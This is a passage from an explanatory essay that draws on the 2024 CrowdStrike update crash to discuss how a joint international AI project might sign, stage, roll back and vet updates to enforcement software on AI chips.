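CrowdStrike missed several chances to catch the mismatch. Its build tools did not compare the two field counts, and all 12 of its automated test cases used a wildcard in field 21. The validator checked the new file against the definition, which listed 21 fields, and passed it. The company trusted the file because a stress test in March and four earlier releases had gone well. It did not test the new patterns on a working sensor before releasing them.

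More signatures would not necessarily have helped, because nine governments running the same validator would all have got the same pass. Approvers of shared enforcement software would need to use different checks, and at least one of them should install each update on a real machine before signing.

### Seventy-eight minutes to withdraw, ten days to recover

CrowdStrike replaced the faulty file after 78 minutes. Computers that connected later were safe, but many that had already crashed could not download the replacement, because Falcon starts early and crashed them again first. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart each machine on a wired network, to improve its chance of downloading the replacement before it crashed. If that failed, someone had to delete the faulty file by hand, and might need a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. CrowdStrike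 introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and about 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July.

Replacing the file removed the trigger but left the mistake in the code. CrowdStrike changed the validator to allow only wildcards in field 21, and promised corrected code for existing versions by 9 August, three weeks after the crash. The company and an outside reviewer concluded that attackers could not exploit the mistake. If members of a joint project faced a similar flaw that attackers could exploit, they would have to keep the affected machines paused until the corrected code was ready, because a rival's attack would bypass the validator.

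### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike added the missing checks and hired two outside companies to review its code and release process. In *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, Meyers (2024) told Congress on the company's behalf that it now releases content files to progressively larger groups of machines and withdraws them if problems appear. At the hearing, he said CrowdStrike had begun to treat these files as code.

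Customers can now take new files early, wait or refuse them. CrowdStrike cannot override that choice, even for an urgent threat. Members of a joint project could not have that much freedom, since a state exploiting a flaw could postpone the patch forever. Members could still choose which of their own machines to update first, as long as they finished by a deadline.

Symantec, another security company, had already taken these precautions. Representative Eric Swalwell noted that a faulty Symantec update had crashed customers' computers in 2007. Symantec then began releasing updates gradually, built a way for computers to return automatically to a working state, and moved some of its code out of the kernel.

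Security companies run software in the kernel because it can see nearly everything on the computer from there and is hard for an attacker to switch off. But Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* warns that kernel code cannot fail and restart like an ordinary program. It recommends keeping only a small sensor in the kernel and doing the rest of the work, such as reading new content, outside it. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) describes a programme that requires the company's security partners to release updates gradually and monitor the results.

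Microsoft's platform for running security products outside the kernel became generally available on 17 November 2026, more than two years after the crash. Microsoft's *What's next* lists CrowdStrike's Falcon as due to adopt it in early 2027. CrowdStrike says the platform will "augment" its kernel-level protection, so the company apparently plans to keep some code in the kernel.

This change would help a joint AI project less than it helps Windows users. If an antivirus program crashes outside the kernel, the computer keeps working with less protection. Enforcement software would have to stop the AI chip when a check crashed, because otherwise a state could deliberately crash the check and run whatever it liked. A faulty update could therefore stop work everywhere, though keeping complicated checks away from the code that counts signatures would still make the system easier to repair.

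### Signatures should follow the possible effect

CrowdStrike reviewed a file slowly if it contained code and quickly if it didn't. Some designs for AI chips would similarly let a smaller majority change a parameter within an agreed range. That limit is sensible, but someone has to test the software across the whole range. Twenty-one short tests, each with a specific value in a different field, would probably have exposed CrowdStrike's mismatch, and the company now requires such tests.

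Even when the software works perfectly, a small change to its data can do as much as new code. The number of signatures should therefore depend on the worst thing a change could do:

| Change | Worst likely effect | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the training limit slightly for everyone | Some planned jobs stop | Smaller majority |
| Set the training limit to zero | Every training run stops | Same as a pause, and it expires like one |
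| Raise the training limit | A state trains a model the others would have refused | Full number |
| Add a public key to the list of approvers | One state gains a second vote | Full number |
| Add a pattern for recognising forbidden jobs | Chips crash or let a forbidden job through | Full number |

The last row is closest to CrowdStrike's file. Members would often want to add such patterns quickly, but nobody can test every possible pattern in advance.

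The member that proposes a change should not choose its category. The software could contain a short list of changes that need fewer signatures and require the full number for everything else. It should also judge small changes by their combined effect, because ten successive increases of 10% would multiply a limit by about 2.6.

### Trying an update on a few machines first

If CrowdStrike had first sent the faulty file to 1% of the affected computers and waited two hours, the file would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes after releasing it. With fewer crashes it might have taken a little longer to react, but 85,000 would probably still have alerted it within the two hours.

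A small sample is enough to reveal a fault that affects most machines, but rare faults need a larger one. If a fault affects a fraction f of machines, the chance that a random sample of n machines includes at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A sample of 300 machines gives a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects one machine in 100. For a fault that affects one in 10,000, the same chance requires about 30,000 machines. Even a large sample can miss a fault that appears only after several weeks, or a back door designed to stay hidden until it receives a signal.

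In a joint project, the machines used to test a patch should come from every member's data centres. If one member supplied them all, it could block a patch by falsely reporting that the patch had failed. The test machines should not hold important model weights, in case the patch makes the weights less secure.

Staged release also conflicts with the aim of patching every site at once, so that nobody can study the patch and attack machines that lack it. The members could resolve this by keeping all the other machines paused during the trial. If they tried a patch on 1% of machines for two hours and on 10% for another two, the pause would last four hours longer. That seems a short delay if it avoids ten days of repairs.

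### Returning to a version with a known flaw

Most of CrowdStrike's customers would have recovered much faster if their computers had automatically gone back to the last working version of the file. An AI chip could do this by storing two versions of its firmware. It would start the new one, test itself, and go back to the old one if the test failed.

Falling back to the old version is risky when that version has a known flaw. Suppose version 7 lets a state decrypt the weights with too few signatures, and version 8 fixes this. If the chip's rollback protection raises the minimum version to 8 before the new firmware has run, and version 8 then fails to start, the chip has no firmware it can run. If the chip waits to raise the minimum until version 8 has started properly, a state could make the start fail on purpose and keep using version 7.

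One answer is to give the chip a small recovery program that can only start it, report its condition and install another signed update. The chip would raise its minimum version to 8 immediately. If version 8 failed, the recovery program would run until version 9 could be installed. The chip could not decrypt weights or run jobs during that time, but nobody would have to visit every machine.

The recovery program would have to stay on the chip permanently, so a flaw in it could be as hard to repair as one in a baseline ruleset. But it would allow far less than a baseline, and could be short enough for every member to study in full. The part that checks signatures on new updates would need the most care, because a flaw there could let a state install anything.

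Members could instead allow a return to the old version after ordinary updates and forbid it after security repairs. But marking a release as a security repair would reveal that the old version has a flaw, which is a problem if members want to hide the repair until every machine has it. It seems safer to forbid the return after every release and rely on the trial to limit how many chips a bad release can stop.

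### False emergencies

Criminals took advantage of the confusion in July 2024. CrowdStrike first warned about them about 16 hours after the faulty file went out, and over the following days it described malware disguised as a recovery manual, a Falcon update and a crash-reporting tool. In a joint project, required signatures would block most fake updates, but a tired official might still sign one, so approvers should accept emergency requests only through a channel they have agreed on and practised using.

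A member of the project could invent a flaw and offer a "repair" that gave it control of the software, doing more harm than a criminal could. It could also exaggerate the danger of a real flaw so that the others approved a large patch without reading it closely. Approvers could ask for several kinds of evidence before signing. The times below are guesses that assume the project has test machines and laboratories ready.

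| Evidence | What it helps to rule out | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories from different alliances make the attack work on a test copy | An invented flaw | 1–6 hours |
| The same attack fails on the patched copy | A patch that does not repair the flaw | Under 1 hour |
| Each approver builds the patch from its source code and compares the hash | A program that differs from the reviewed code | 1–3 hours |
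| Reviewers undo each change in turn and repeat the attack and the ordinary tests | Additions with no clear purpose | 2–6 hours |
| A small sample of machines runs the patch | An update that crashes most machines | 2–4 hours |

Reviewers could do much of this work in parallel, so they might finish within a day. Undoing the changes one at a time is the best way to find extra code. If the attack still fails without a particular change and every ordinary test still passes, the member that wrote the change should explain why it is there. Someone would still have to read the patch, because a skilled programmer could hide a back door in a line that the repair needs.

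Some real flaws would fail the first test, as PHP's would have in 2024. Without a working demonstration, approvers could still agree to a pause or a temporary patch that only makes the software refuse more. They should not approve any other new code on the emergency path until somebody has reproduced the attack.

A state hoarding a flaw could pass every test. It could wait for a political crisis, report the flaw while the other governments were distracted, and offer a patch it had spent months preparing. The flaw would be real, and the patch might repair it while adding a much less obvious one. The project could reduce this danger by having engineers from other alliances write the emergency patch, even if the member that reported the flaw already had one. This would take longer, but that member would then gain little more from its report than a pause at a time it chose.
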